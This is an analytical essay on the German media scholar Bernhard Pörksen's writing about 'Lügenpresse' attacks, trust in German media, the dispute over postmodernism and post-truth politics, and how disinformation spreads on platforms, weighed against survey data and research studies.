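# Bernhard Pörksen on fake news, post-truth politics and the "Lügenpresse" attacks on journalism

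## The "Lügenpresse" chants and Pörksen's reading of distrust in the media

Bernhard Pörksen, born in 1969, is a German media scholar who has been professor of media studies at the University of Tübingen since 2008. He regularly comments on the press, propaganda and digital platforms in German newspapers and on the radio. After studying German, journalism and biology in Hamburg, he trained at the weekly *Deutsches Allgemeines Sonntagsblatt*. He has since written for *Die Zeit*, *Der Spiegel* and many other papers, according to his University of Tübingen staff page, *Prof Dr. Bernhard Pörksen*. His 1999 doctorate examined media and the language of neo-Nazi groups, and how these groups construct enemies. He then wrote books with the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and the biologist Humberto Maturana on constructivism, the view that observers build their own picture of reality. His other main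 subject is public outrage. In *Die Empörungsgesellschaft* he described a shift from "media democracy" to an "outrage democracy" in which scandal is a constant threat, and in *Die große Gereiztheit* (2021) he looked for ways out of collective agitation.

### An old insult and its English cousin

"Lügenpresse" means "lying press", and very different groups have used the word. Catholic and Protestant writers used it against each other during the Kulturkampf, the struggle between the Prussian state and the Catholic Church in the 1870s. German and French newspapers did the same in the First World War, as did socialist and capitalist media in the Cold War, according to a set of theses by the Haus der Pressefreiheit (2021), a German press-freedom initiative. National Socialist propagandists used it against Jewish, left-wing and foreign papers, and this use most affects how the word is understood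 today. The Haus der Pressefreiheit nonetheless warns journalists against dismissing the charge by pointing to the Nazis. That seems right, because so many groups have used the word that shouting it does not prove someone is a Nazi, though it does not identify any particular false report either.

The return of the term "Lügenpresse" began with the war in Ukraine. In the spring of 2014, activists on Facebook accused German media of falsifying their Ukraine coverage to bring about a new world war, and within hours thousands of similar comments filled the pages of the big German-language outlets. Half a year later, the anti-Islam and anti-immigration movement Pegida began to march in Dresden, and its supporters chanted "Lügenpresse". A jury of language critics chose the term as the "Unwort" (un-word) of 2014. Jackob, Schultz and colleagues (2023) recall in *Medienvertrauen in Deutschland* that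 journalists began asking media trust researchers at the University of Mainz the same anxious questions over and over: why do people no longer trust us, and why do so many hate us?

The English phrase "fake news" has two meanings, which often muddles this debate. It can refer to fabricated reports presented as journalism, such as the invented 2016 story that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump. It can also be a label that a politician applies to real journalism. Trump used it against the leading American media on Twitter and at press conferences, and Müller (2018), in *Polarisierung des Publikums*, cites his "You are Fake News!" alongside the Pegida chant as a populist attack on the press. Like "Lügenpresse", the label lets a speaker accuse a whole profession of deceit without naming an error. Journalists cannot rebut the accusation with a correction, because the speaker has already called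 them liars.

### Agitators, milieus and newsrooms

Pörksen wrote about the hostility several times between 2014 and 2016. His reasoning is easiest to follow in *Trump's Triumph and the Responsibility of the Media* (Pörksen, 2016), an essay published in the Austrian daily *Die Presse* three days after the American election. He begins by arguing for a "systemic" view, which looks at a web of effects rather than a single cause, and he calls Trump the profiteer of a radically changed media world.

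Pörksen says that Trump lies openly, dismisses unwelcome stories as the work of dishonest journalists and keeps repeating that with him everything will be different and better. He argues that Trump could shrug off reports of real scandals because he exploited an existing climate of suspicion toward the media, which he did not create by himself.

Part of that climate comes from what Pörksen calls milieus of self-affirmation, groups of like-minded people who reinforce one another's anger at the establishment and despair over their own lack of prospects. Thirteen million Twitter followers, angry bloggers and radio hosts gave Trump a power over public debate that no editor could check, and the established media lost control over what was acceptable to say in public. Pörksen's argument does not rely on fabricated reports, so it avoids most of the criticism in *Schuldzuweisungen in einer Welt nach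 Trump* (2016), a commentary published a month later by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The commentary objects to blaming fake news or big data for the election result because people who do so always assume that only others believe the media blindly. Part of this objection still applies to Pörksen, since the self-affirming milieus he describes also consist of other people.

Pörksen blames journalists at the greatest length. He accuses the leading American investigative reporters of ignoring Trump's dishonesty for far too long, out of wishful thinking and from inside their own filter bubble. He accuses television of a "bizarre symbiosis" with the candidate. Ratings rose by up to 170 per cent when Trump was on air, and Leslie Moonves, the head of CBS, remarked that Trump might not be good for America but was "damned good for CBS". Finally, Pörksen complains that reporting had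 lost its political content. Commentators asked whether Clinton smiled too little and whether Trump was too irritable, while NATO, the practical obstacles to a border wall and the deportation of millions of people received little attention. In Pörksen's view, this psychological analysis from a distance made two very unequal candidates look equivalent.

Pörksen ends by saying that only this depoliticised reporting made it possible for a political novice to prevail. This is hard to reconcile with his opening, which rules out a decisive cause, and he offers no evidence that more coverage of policy would have changed the outcome. In DW's *Journalism in Crisis* (2016), a German television discussion held six days after his essay appeared, Matthew Karnitschnig of Politico called it a myth that good journalism had failed, because he thought reporters had explored the Trump phenomenon well. His view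 counts against Pörksen's charge that investigative reporters looked away, but does little to weaken Pörksen's criticism of television.

The essay is about the United States. Pörksen calls Medienverdrossenheit, or media disaffection, "rampant" but gives no figures. Whether the diagnosis fits Germany depends a good deal on what "Medienverdrossenheit" means.

### What the surveys measured

Fawzi and Obermaier, in *Unzufriedenheit*, complain that German writers use "media disaffection" to mean quite different things. They list two texts by Pörksen, a 2014 article in *Die Zeit* and a 2016 book afterword, among those that treat it as a synonym for distrust. They define disaffection more broadly, as a negative attitude that comprises dissatisfaction with what journalists deliver, distrust, and a rejection of the structures and norms of the media. They adapt the scheme from the political scientist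 David Easton's theory of support for governments. Satisfaction rises and falls with the coverage, trust is a generalisation from many such experiences and changes more slowly, and belief in the legitimacy of the media is the most deeply rooted.

Without these distinctions, it is easy to confuse an annoyed subscriber with a chanting marcher. An article on the website StopFake describes a reader named Beck who felt, after the assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, that the media had ignored her fears, but who was still horrified by the idea of cancelling her subscription to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. When *Der Spiegel* raised the question of trust in February 2016, more than 1,200 readers wrote in, most of them approvingly. Many of the critical letters expressed disappointment and anger, but few expressed hatred.

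In December 2014 ZAPP, the media magazine of the public broadcaster NDR, reported the poll that most alarmed German newsrooms, in which 63 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in coverage of the Ukraine conflict. The figure is bad, but it concerns one topic, and people commonly trust reports on a bitterly disputed topic less than they trust the media in general. The Mainz long-term study, the most detailed German series on the subject, shows the same gap ten years later. For late 2024, Fawzi, Ziegele and colleagues (2025), in *Stabiles Medienvertrauen auch in Zeiten politischer Umbrüche*, found that 47 per cent trusted the media on important matters, while 40 per cent trusted the coverage of Ukraine, 31 per cent that of migration and 27 per cent that of the war in Gaza.

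There is no collapse in the long-run data either. Müller summarises an analysis by researchers in Munich of surveys from 1990 onwards. The share of Germans with great or very great trust in the media stayed between 30 and 40 per cent for two decades and has repeatedly passed 40 per cent since 2010. Müller adds that this picture is incomplete, because the Munich analysis counted only people with high trust. The Mainz researchers also counted those with low trust. In the table, the figures for 2008 and 2016 are from Müller, those for 2023 and 2024 are from Fawzi and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

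| Year | Trust (%) | Distrust (%) | Everyone else (%) | Trust minus distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 29 | 9 | 62 | +20 |
| 2016 | 41 | 22 | 37 | +19 |
| 2023 | 44 | 25 | 31 | +19 |
| 2024 | 47 | 20 | 33 | +27 |

A hostile minority can grow while average trust holds steady. If each trusting person scores plus one, each distrustful person minus one and everybody else zero, the average was 0.20 in 2008 and 0.19 in 2016, even though the distrustful group had more than doubled. The undecided middle had shrunk by 25 points, and the two camps had shared the gain almost equally. The average therefore didn't reflect the growing hostility that journalists were meeting in the street and in their inboxes.

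The Mainz series has no measurement between 2008 and 2015, when distrust already stood at 19 per cent, so it cannot show whether the rise came with Ukraine and Pegida or years earlier. The 2015 wave was also a small field study that the institute ran itself, before a polling company took over the interviews.

It is less certain why both camps should grow at once. Müller connects the split with populism, the belief that a corrupt elite is cheating a united people. He cites experiments and surveys in which media reports that took up populist criticism of elites raised agreement with it only among people who already leaned that way, and tended to put off the rest. He also cites the sociologist Cornelia Koppetsch, who found supporters of populist movements in every social class. They share a fear of losing status in an open, international society, more than actual poverty. This partly supports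 Pörksen's remark about despair in the self-affirming milieus, though it puts less weight on Twitter and more on the leanings and fears people already have when they log on.

The 2024 wave shows how political the division has become. Interviewers telephoned 1,203 adults and asked whether one can trust the media when it comes to really important things, such as environmental problems, health hazards, political scandals and crises. The margin of error is three percentage points. Trust was 71 per cent among supporters of the Greens and of the Left party, and 15 per cent among supporters of the far-right AfD. Region mattered little. Trust was 43 per cent in the east, excluding Berlin, and 47 per cent in the west, a smaller gap than the pictures from Dresden would suggest.

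Fawzi and colleagues reject talk of a crisis of trust, arguing that the distrustful group has been about the same size for decades but now gets more attention and speaks in a sharper tone. Their description fits the years since 2016 well enough, but "for decades" is hard to reconcile with the 9 per cent figure for 2008. An interview published by the Grimme Online Award (2015), a German prize for online journalism, contained an early version of the same view: Pegida was a minority, and media that magnified it were producing a self-fulfilling prophecy that chiefly helped Pegida.

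One trend in the Mainz data is less comforting. In 2024, a fifth of respondents agreed with the "Lügenpresse" charge that the media systematically lie to the population, up from 14 per cent two years earlier. The share who thought that the media undermine freedom of expression was also a fifth, up five points in a year and the highest value so far. Overall trust did not fall in the same period, so the change is that sceptics are making more serious accusations. More recently, Leibniz-HBI's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of German internet users generally trust the news, a stable share. The figure comes from the survey that Hölig, Behre and colleagues (2026) evaluated for Germany in *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026*. That survey has a different population and a different question, so one cannot simply add its figure to the Mainz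 series.

### Distrust with reasons

The distrustful may be right, and some prominent journalists thought they had a point. Giovanni di Lorenzo, editor-in-chief of *Die Zeit*, said that in the refugee crisis the media had let the government use them, ignored the population's fears, and needlessly invited the suspicion that they were in league with the powerful. In *Tijd voor verandering*, the television reporter Bünz (2016) found little to say against that. An essay published by the Grimme Online Award (2015) located the fault further back, in journalists who for a long time had not known their readers and viewers and had not wanted to.

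Müller makes the most careful case. He argues that German journalists increasingly come from the same educated, urban and liberal milieu as many leading politicians, scholars and managers, so they can treat certain positions as settled without being told to. His examples are the beliefs that states should aim for debt-free budgets and that privatising public services benefits everyone. He dismisses the idea of a conspiracy between press and politics, since political reporters cannot work without regular contact with politicians. The same press could be merciless toward individuals, as it was toward the former federal president Christian Wulff. A reader may therefore see politicians hounded from office and still feel, with some justice, that nobody in the paper disputes the things that matter to him.

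Pörksen's essay shares only part of this criticism. He too says journalists live in a bubble, and his complaint about personality stories closely resembles one made in Germany. In a 2018 article hosted by the Otto Brenner Stiftung, a trade-union foundation, the journalism scholar Michael Haller mocked reporters who covered the failed coalition talks in Berlin by naming a secret winner and a "zombie", and who did not find out which positions had divided the parties. But Pörksen faults the American media for being too soft on a populist and making him look like an equal of his opponent, while the German critics fault their press for being too close to the government and too unwilling to listen to people who disagreed with it. An editor who accepted both complaints could still be stuck, because blunter reporting on how unfit a populist candidate is will look like further proof to the fifth of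 the public who already believe the media lie.

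## The dispute over whether postmodern philosophy produced post-truth politics

While demonstrators accused journalists of lying, academics argued about why politicians lied so freely. "Postfaktisch", the German counterpart of "post-truth", became German word of the year in 2016, after the Brexit referendum and Trump's election. Some philosophers and columnists blamed postmodernism, a name for a loose group of thinkers, most influential in universities in the 1980s and 1990s, who doubted that anyone can describe the world from a neutral standpoint. The thinkers named usually include Jean Baudrillard, Jean-François Lyotard, Richard Rorty, Judith Butler and Heinz von Foerster, with whom Pörksen wrote his first book.

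Pörksen replied in *Die Zeit* in 2017, under a headline that translates as "Are we to blame for all this?". The expanded version, *Die neuen Wahrheitskriege* ("The New Truth Wars"), appeared in a media studies journal in 2018.

### The charge

The accusation is older than Trump's candidacy. Its best-known proponent is Maurizio Ferraris, a philosopher in Turin and co-founder of the new realism movement, which holds that a world exists independently of our thinking and that we can know it. Ferraris writes in *New Realism* that the movement began on 23 June 2011 in a restaurant in Naples, where he proposed the name to his German colleague Markus Gabriel. Ferraris (2011) argued in *Nuovo Realismo* that recent history had refuted two postmodern dogmas, that society constructs reality and can manage it at will, and that truth and objectivity are useless notions. His evidence was media populism,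 the wars after 11 September 2001 and the economic crisis. In *Manifesto of New Realism*, Ferraris (2014) grants that postmodernists had good arguments against dogmatic realism, but thinks their ideas have reached a dead end.

A sentence from Ferraris's manifesto, saying that the populists have made real what the postmodernists dreamed of, spread around the world. Ferraris had in mind Silvio Berlusconi, whom he suspected of being a postmodern illusionist, and Karl Rove, the adviser to George W. Bush, who boasted that America was an empire and created its own reality. Other writers later made the same charge about Putin and Trump. Pörksen quotes a typical example from *Scientific American*, whose author argued that postmodernists had unwittingly laid the philosophical foundation for a return of authoritarianism.

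In that sentence, Ferraris describes a resemblance but does not claim that any populist learned anything from a philosopher. Populists could have fulfilled the philosophers' dream without their influence, and Ferraris may have misunderstood that dream. The literary scholar Albrecht Koschorke (2018), in *Linksruck der Fakten*, finds a nostalgic core in these theories and points out that Lyotard complained at length about what the postmodern age had lost. If Koschorke is right, Berlusconi's television shows resembled what Lyotard feared more than what he hoped for.

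### Who read Baudrillard?

Pörksen first replies that the evidence for influence is extremely weak. The critics keep repeating the same five quotations. He writes that nobody has ever caught Trump reading Rorty or seen Berlusconi carrying a Baudrillard paperback. The most notorious quotation comes from a 1991 interview in *Der Spiegel*, in which Baudrillard called the Gulf War a giant show that was not really taking place. Pörksen finds the interview pitiful in every respect but asks whether it ever had any political effect.

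This rebuts the idea that politicians took their methods from philosophy, but not a subtler version of the charge. A commentator on *Zeit Online* argued that Trump could win only because intellectuals had already discredited the concept of truth, so that people no longer really held his lies against him. This claim is about the public, so it doesn't depend on whether Trump read philosophy. Pörksen answers that postmodernism never had power over the public. He argues that it became too powerful in humanities and social science seminars, which have little political influence, and that the critics confuse the mood there with the state of the world.

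He gives no evidence for this, but the election result makes it plausible. The Bremen sociologist Nils Kumkar (2023), in *Die Wahrheitskrise als Krise gesellschaftlicher Selbstverständigung*, calls Trump's victory almost provocatively conventional. The party that has been out of the White House for two full terms usually wins it back, and Trump mobilised people who tend to vote Republican anyway. The result fits the normal pattern so well that it can be explained without Lyotard.

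### Von Foerster's warning

Pörksen concedes that a philosophy that set out to challenge authority has become an authority itself in university seminars. Introductory books tell undergraduates that more or less everything is a construction, and he hears students and teachers repeating "there is no truth" or "we invent reality" like articles of faith.

Pörksen saw this happen up close. Von Foerster, whom the Nazis classed as a quarter Jew, had survived their rule in Berlin and wanted a way of thinking that would protect people against dogma. His constructivism starts from the nervous system. The senses turn everything they meet into the same kind of electrical impulse, so the brain has to work out by its own rules what is there. In 1998 he and Pörksen published a book of conversations called *Wahrheit ist die Erfindung eines Lügners* ("Truth Is the Invention of a Liar"). Late in life von Foerster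 became an academic star and warned his admirers against turning constructivism into a dogma. Pörksen once suggested that he crown his work by demolishing constructivism. Von Foerster laughed, thought about it briefly and declined, because such an attack would have made him as grim as his opponents. He wanted constructivism to remain a sceptical way of questioning what realists take for granted.

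Pörksen therefore has a stake in the dispute, and it goes beyond one early book. In *Konstruktivismus oder „Neuer Realismus“?*, the communication scholar Hektor Haarkötter quotes him as writing that constructivism should decisively shape how universities train journalists. This stake does not weaken his point about the missing evidence, and it lends some weight to his complaint about the seminars, because there he is criticizing his own side.

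### Postmodern fundamentalism

Pörksen uses the term "postmodern fundamentalism" for a style of propaganda that combines total scepticism with rigid dogma. He says Trump and Putin deny any reality that does not suit them, from climate change to breaches of international law, while they push through a single nationalist truth that they never question. A consistent constructivist would have to doubt his own position as well, but Trump and Putin are realists about their own views.

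Anyone who wants to understand the technique should study the American tobacco industry and the deniers of man-made climate change. Pörksen describes their method in three steps:

1. Attack the established experts and the institutions that establish facts.
2. Build up pseudo-experts and seemingly neutral organisations, which help to turn an empirical finding into a matter of opinion.
3. Celebrate the resulting doubt in public, and meanwhile keep working to impose your own dogma.

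The communication scholar Christoph Neuberger (2021), in *Der Zweifel als Waffe*, sides with Pörksen. He considers concrete political and economic interests a more plausible cause than subtle theories of knowledge, and cites Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's research on the tobacco industry, which knowingly played down the harm of smoking for decades. He explains that the tactic works because scientists doubt methodically as part of their job, so a lobbyist who is paid to doubt can easily look like one of them.

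In 2014 Putin sent soldiers to Crimea, aggressively denied their presence and eventually admitted it. Pörksen mentions this in half a sentence, to mock the idea that Putin had prepared himself by reading the Baudrillard interview, but the episode is also a useful test of the link between postmodern philosophy and post-truth politics. A man who believed that there are only interpretations would have had nothing to deny. The denial was worth making because the soldiers were there and it mattered whether other people knew. Putin did not have to doubt anything himself when he denied their presence or when he admitted it, least of all Russia's claim to the peninsula.

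The case therefore supports Pörksen's view that such rulers treat truth as a tool. It is weaker evidence for a new style of propaganda, since a denial followed by an admission is an ordinary lie and does not depend on general scepticism. The tobacco campaign fits the three steps much better, because the companies only had to keep people unsure whether cigarettes were harmful, without convincing anyone that they were healthy.

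The name is also awkward, because Pörksen spends most of the essay clearing postmodern philosophy of blame and then calls the method he blames instead "postmodern". If that method comes from public relations, he concedes part of the accusation he has just rejected by using the word.

He thinks the method succeeds today because power over public information has shifted. His reasons include social networks that present sense and nonsense side by side, a public relations industry with almost five employees for every American journalist, and a crisis of trust in journalism in the United States and Europe. The crisis of trust is doubtful in Germany, given the Mainz surveys.

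Pörksen ends the essay by appealing to scholars in the humanities and social sciences to stop fighting over schools of thought and publicly defend the open society and empirically established knowledge. To do so, they would have to relearn how to write polemics and quick essays, and stop treating a pointed sentence as proof of shallowness.

### Can a constructivist defend a fact?

"Empirically secured knowledge" is a surprising phrase from Pörksen, who co-wrote *Truth Is the Invention of a Liar*. Haarkötter, who criticises him by name, thinks a constructivist is not entitled to use it. Journalists claim to report what happened, and German press law obliges them to tell the truth. A statement about the world can be true only if it matches a world that exists outside the statement. Constructivists give up that external check. If every account is one observer's construction, then so is constructivism,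 and its supporters cannot claim that it is true.

Some constructivists replace truth with agreement, so that a claim counts as true when the participants in a discussion accept it. Haarkötter replies that a society without human rights might well agree on a falsehood. One could object that its members were forced to agree and did not really believe it, but this objection already distinguishes between what people agree on and what is true.

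Neuberger, in *Journalistische Objektivität*, adds an objection to radical constructivism. Suppose two journalists who have never spoken to each other describe the same unexpected explosion in the same way. A realist can easily explain the match, since both saw the explosion. A radical constructivist has to explain why their constructions match when they had no time to coordinate them. Neuberger also notes that constructivists rely on brain research to prove that we have no access to reality, although brains are part of that reality. The literary scholar Siegfried J. Schmidt, a leading German constructivist, gave up the biological argument for this reason.

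Neuberger's own proposal begins by clarifying the word "construction". Editors select news by criteria they have chosen, and people create institutions such as money by collectively recognising them. Both are constructions, but neither makes facts unknowable. For instance, a border exists only because people recognise it, but whether a soldier has crossed it is still an objective question.

Neuberger then agrees with the sceptic that we can never rule out error. Nor can we fully justify a claim, because every justification invites a demand for another, and we end up going on forever, arguing in a circle or simply stopping. He concludes that knowledge requires good reasons, not certainty. Someone has good reasons when they have followed the methods that apply in their context, which are strict in courts and laboratories and looser in everyday life. People keep these methods as long as they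 help in the search for truth and revise them when they don't.

For journalism, this allows argument at three levels: a particular report, the professional standards the newsroom applied to it, and the theory that justifies those standards. A doubt counts only if it names a possible error that is relevant in the situation. An editor must deal with the objection "The photograph shows a different town", but need not answer "How do you know they aren't all lying?" until the speaker adds a reason. This requirement is a good defence against the tobacco method, which depends on treating every conceivable doubt as serious.

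The realist objection does not defeat this position, because Neuberger keeps truth as the goal. A reporter can follow every rule and still get something wrong that needs correcting. Haarkötter reaches a similar compromise, which he says could be called either "moderate realism" or "gentle constructivism".

Whether Pörksen can use that defence depends on what he rejects. Haarkötter cites him as someone who dismisses truth altogether. Neuberger quotes him as rejecting only "absolute" ideas of truth, and as warning both camps against closing themselves off in dogma. On Neuberger's reading, Pörksen can call Putin a liar without contradicting himself, and the 2018 essay makes sense only on that reading. But it also makes his constructivism rather tame. Neuberger remarks that hardly anyone claims absolute certainty, so rejecting it is not very original.

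### An old alarm, and an old vice

In *Medien, Universitäten, Lügen*, a reply the journal printed directly after Pörksen's essay, the media theorist Claus Pias (2018) sees in the essay a pattern that critics of the media have followed for a century. They announce that something fundamental is at stake, express shock that people can no longer tell what is real, blame a new medium, and judge it against an older one that is disappearing. Karl Kraus wrote this way about newspapers, Günther Anders about television and Vilém Flusser about images.

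The description fits Pörksen's pages on digital media well, including the regret for quality journalism, but it is a weak refutation, because a warning can follow a familiar pattern and still be correct. Pias does not examine whether this one is. The pattern is a reason to ask for figures, and Pörksen gives few. He describes the propaganda style as new in its dimensions but does not compare it with anything earlier. Neuberger cites the *Washington Post*'s count of 30,000 false or misleading statements by Trump up to January 2021, but without a similar count for earlier presidents, this figure cannot show how much has changed.

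Pias also complains that Pörksen calls for an "epistemology of resistance" without saying what it would look like or where it would take place. This is slightly unfair, because Pörksen uses the phrase for a question he credits to the new realists, namely which kind of philosophy could help against demagogues. But he calls it the question that really matters and then leaves it unanswered. His closing appeal concerns how scholars should write, and includes very little about how they should reply to someone who denies climate change. Neuberger's account of good reasons and relevant doubts, published a year earlier with a note thanking Pörksen for his comments, would have provided much of what is missing.

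Pias makes the related criticism that theory seems powerless in one half of Pörksen's essay and dangerous in the other. He overstates this, since Pörksen never says that constructivism damaged politics and describes damage only to universities. Pias is more convincing when he asks why, if scholars have as little influence as Pörksen says, anyone should expect them to achieve so much outside the seminar room.

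In his last objection, Pias suggests that people who are outraged by fake news assume that truth used to prevail in politics. He cites Hannah Arendt, who wrote that truthfulness never counted among the political virtues. Renaissance and baroque writers discussed at length when a prince may deceive, and according to a Latin maxim of the time, whoever cannot dissemble cannot rule. Politicians' duty to be truthful is fairly recent and came from the Enlightenment and from democratic ideas about transparency and control.

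This is the best of his objections, since Machiavelli would easily have understood a ruler who hides a military operation, as in Crimea. But it does not follow that nothing needs explaining, or that criticism is naive. Pias himself points out that Arendt criticised the American government's deceptions in the Vietnam War. The tobacco method also differs from princely deceit in a way that matters for journalists. A reporter can expose a prince who wants people to believe a particular falsehood by showing that it is false, but a campaign meant only to keep a question open can survive any number of exposures.

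### What "alternative facts" do

Kumkar has studied how "alternative facts" work in conversation. The phrase comes from Trump's adviser Kellyanne Conway, who used it in a television interview about the size of his inauguration crowd. Most research on the subject is about who believes such claims and why, but Kumkar doubts that belief is the main issue.

One of Kumkar's cases is a discussion of the government's coronavirus measures on the AfD's Facebook page. Some participants wrote that the virus was just the annual flu. Others thought it was so infectious that masks could not stop it, and others suspected that it did not exist. These claims cannot all be true, but the participants expressly agreed with one another because they all rejected the official version. Kumkar found the same thing in the summary of a 2009 report by an organisation of climate change deniers. It stated that the climate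 was not changing, that solar winds were changing it, and that a warmer world would be desirable anyway.

Kumkar concludes that alternative facts are really denials. They express the speakers' distrust and in practice delay the point when everyone has to treat a piece of knowledge as settled. This supports Pörksen's claim that doubt serves as a tool, but it also corrects him, since Kumkar thinks it makes no difference whether the speakers know what they are doing. The Facebook users did not need a three-step plan or any firm truth of their own beyond the conviction that the government was up to something.

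Kumkar also doubts that more people believe false things than before. Long-term surveys in the United States and Western Europe show no marked rise in agreement with conspiracy theories, and in Germany the Mainz researchers found that it fell between 2016 and 2020. Survey answers can also express loyalty. In an experiment by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, passionate Trump supporters appeared to endorse his claim about the inauguration crowd to show their support. Tens of millions of Americans told pollsters that the 2020 election had been stolen, but fewer than 10,000 took to the streets on 6 January 2021, far fewer than one would expect if they sincerely believed they had witnessed a coup. Kumkar admits that inaction does not prove disbelief. His German figures also end in 2020, before the rise in the "Lügenpresse" charge between 2022 and 2024.

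If Kumkar is right, new realists and postmodernists have both made the mistake of treating alternative facts as claims to truth and then arguing about what truth is. This is also a problem for scholars who want to follow Pörksen's appeal, because anyone who publicly refutes a false claim also signals that the matter is still under discussion, which is all the denier needs. Kumkar would rather they first asked in which conflicts a shared set of facts is achievable at all. That is sensible advice for dealing with the people who post such claims, but it is less helpful for dealing with undecided readers, about whom his cases provide very little evidence.

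## How disinformation spreads through platforms and generative AI

The tobacco industry spread doubt long before Facebook existed, so Pörksen has to explain why the same method should do more damage today. His explanation is the way digital media distribute information. He set it out in *Die große Gereiztheit* ("The Great Irritability", 2018) and sharpened it in a 2022 essay whose title means "Disinformation Kills". Disinformation is false or misleading information spread deliberately to deceive the public. His main example begins with a frightened child's lie to her mother, which does not fit this definition.

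### The Lisa case

In January 2016 a 13-year-old girl of Russian descent disappeared for thirty hours in Berlin-Marzahn. She told her mother that three men of southern appearance had abducted and raped her. In fact, she had spent the night at a friend's flat, apparently because she feared a meeting between her parents and her school.

Pörksen reconstructs what followed almost day by day. On 14 January the rumour was spreading on Facebook and Twitter, along with the claim that politicians and the media were hushing the case up. A day later angry people appeared at a refugee hostel in Marzahn, where windows broke and a security guard was injured. On 16 January Channel One, Russia's most popular television station, reported that foreigners had raped the girl and that the police were doing nothing. Translated clips drew millions of clicks, and the far-right NPD held a rally the same day. Later,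 700 people demonstrated outside the chancellery.

On 26 January the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, accused the German authorities of neglecting the case out of political correctness. His German counterpart, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, sharply rejected the accusation. A few days later the public prosecutor announced that the girl had made the crime up. Investigators did discover that two men had committed a serious sexual offence against her earlier, but the protests were about the crime she had invented.

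Pörksen says the affair would not have happened in this form without digital media. The dates partly support him, since the trouble at the hostel came a day before the Channel One broadcast. But a television station, a political party and a government then spread the story much further. Pörksen himself mentions that many Russian Germans still followed the media of their old country, which they could have done with just a satellite dish.

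### From open access to a lost common ground

Pörksen's general explanation starts with open access. Everyone with a smartphone can publish, and editors are no longer the only ones who decide what reaches the public. He welcomes much of this, because digital networks also let victims accuse their tormentors and have helped to bring down despots.

Platforms then determine which of these voices get heard. In the foreword to the 2021 paperback, Pörksen writes that platforms favour what is interesting over what is relevant. Emotional posts hold people's attention, and the longer users stay, the more data the companies can collect and sell to advertisers. In 2025 he said on *Streitkultur*, a podcast by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), that Google, Amazon and Meta had taken more than half of the world's advertising revenue the previous year, while local journalism was being starved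 of money. He calls this "digital feudalism" because almost anyone may speak but a handful of companies own the space.

People who want to stir up conflict benefit from these incentives and don't need to manipulate the platforms, because angry posts already spread easily. Pörksen is referring to paid trolls, intelligence services and populists who practise what he calls postmodern fundamentalism. He says in the bpb podcast that individual "disinformation professionals" systematically fed existing mistrust during the pandemic.

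Disinformation ultimately leaves people without a shared picture of reality. A popular explanation is the "filter bubble", the internet activist Eli Pariser's term for a personalised world in which users see only what suits them. Pörksen doubts that anyone online can live in a sealed bubble. He describes instead a "filter clash", in which connected people constantly run into opinions and ways of life they would rather not see.

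In the bpb podcast, however, he said that users can google themselves into a bubble and collect confirmation until they wrongly think they are the majority. Bubbles and filter clashes can coexist if people look for confirmation but still cannot avoid their opponents. The difference matters for anyone who wants to help, because someone in a bubble needs to hear opposing views, which someone suffering from a filter clash may already have heard enough of.

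Pörksen anticipates the objection that every new medium has caused the same alarm. He calls the announcement of a new epoch an old genre that tends to overlook continuity, and Claus Pias made a similar criticism of him in the same year. Pörksen still sees a real break, because paper, film and tape decayed and had a limited reach, whereas anyone can copy a digital file and show it to a huge audience out of context. He also rejects digital determinism, comparing the media environment to a flexible corset in which people can still act responsibly or irresponsibly. This makes his account more believable but harder to test, because it fits a user who stays calm as well as one who rages.

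### Three claims about the damage

In *Desinformation tötet*, written for World Press Freedom Day in 2022, Pörksen called three findings undeniable. The broadest is that the systematic pollution of information destabilises democracies worldwide and helps their illiberal opponents. He says "numerous studies" show this in detail but names none. He does list events, including the Brexit campaigns and Trump's election victory "with the help of Putin's trolls".

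Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) have since examined those trolls' activity during the 2016 campaign in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign...*. They compared the survey answers of almost 1,500 Americans with what had appeared in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw far more of this material than others. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study covers only one platform and leaves out other Russian operations, such as the theft of Democratic emails. It still counts against the idea that the trolls helped Trump much, who could already rely on most of the people they reached.

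Pörksen also argues that disinformation leaves societies unable to solve long crises. His example is climate change, which he says requires basic agreement about reality, a common focus and long-term planning, all of which propaganda and platform incentives together undermine. He doesn't name a country whose climate policy failed for this reason. The argument is plausible for outright denial, which can delay a decision for years. But people who accept climate science still disagree about who should pay for a new heating system, and fact-checking cannot settle that.

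Pörksen's last claim, which is also in the essay's title, is that disinformation kills. He writes that it does so "directly", because at some point followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, reach for their weapons or storm the Capitol, and the Reichsbürger, who deny that the Federal Republic legally exists, start shooting. These are the most concrete pieces of evidence in the essay, but "directly" goes too far, since most people who hold such beliefs never attack anyone. The essay's only figure on reach measures how soon new TikTok users come across false reports on the war in Ukraine, but not how the reports affect them.

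Pörksen's claim about killing can be true even if very few people believe the falsehoods. The crowd that overran the Capitol on 6 January 2021 was tiny compared with the number of Americans who told pollsters that the election had been stolen. His other two claims are about whole societies, so they depend much more on how many people disinformation reaches and how it affects them.

### Reach and polarisation

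Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the behavioural research in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and concluded that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe. People in this fringe are strongly motivated to look for such material, so it is often a mistake to blame algorithms for what they see. The evidence comes mainly from the United States and Western Europe, and the problem could be worse elsewhere.

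This weakens the middle of Pörksen's chain more than its beginning. Open access allows a small group to publish whatever it likes, but the platforms do not promote most of it to everyone else. A rumour can still do harm when average exposure is low. The Lisa story began in one community and became national news because people with far larger audiences took it up. A study that counts visits to dubious websites would miss most of what followed.

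Two recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, tested the claim that platforms make people angrier at each other. In one, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 American election campaign. For ten days, a browser extension reordered their feeds to show some of them more posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and others fewer. Seeing more of these posts made users' feelings towards the other party about two points colder on a 100-point scale, and seeing fewer made them about two points warmer.

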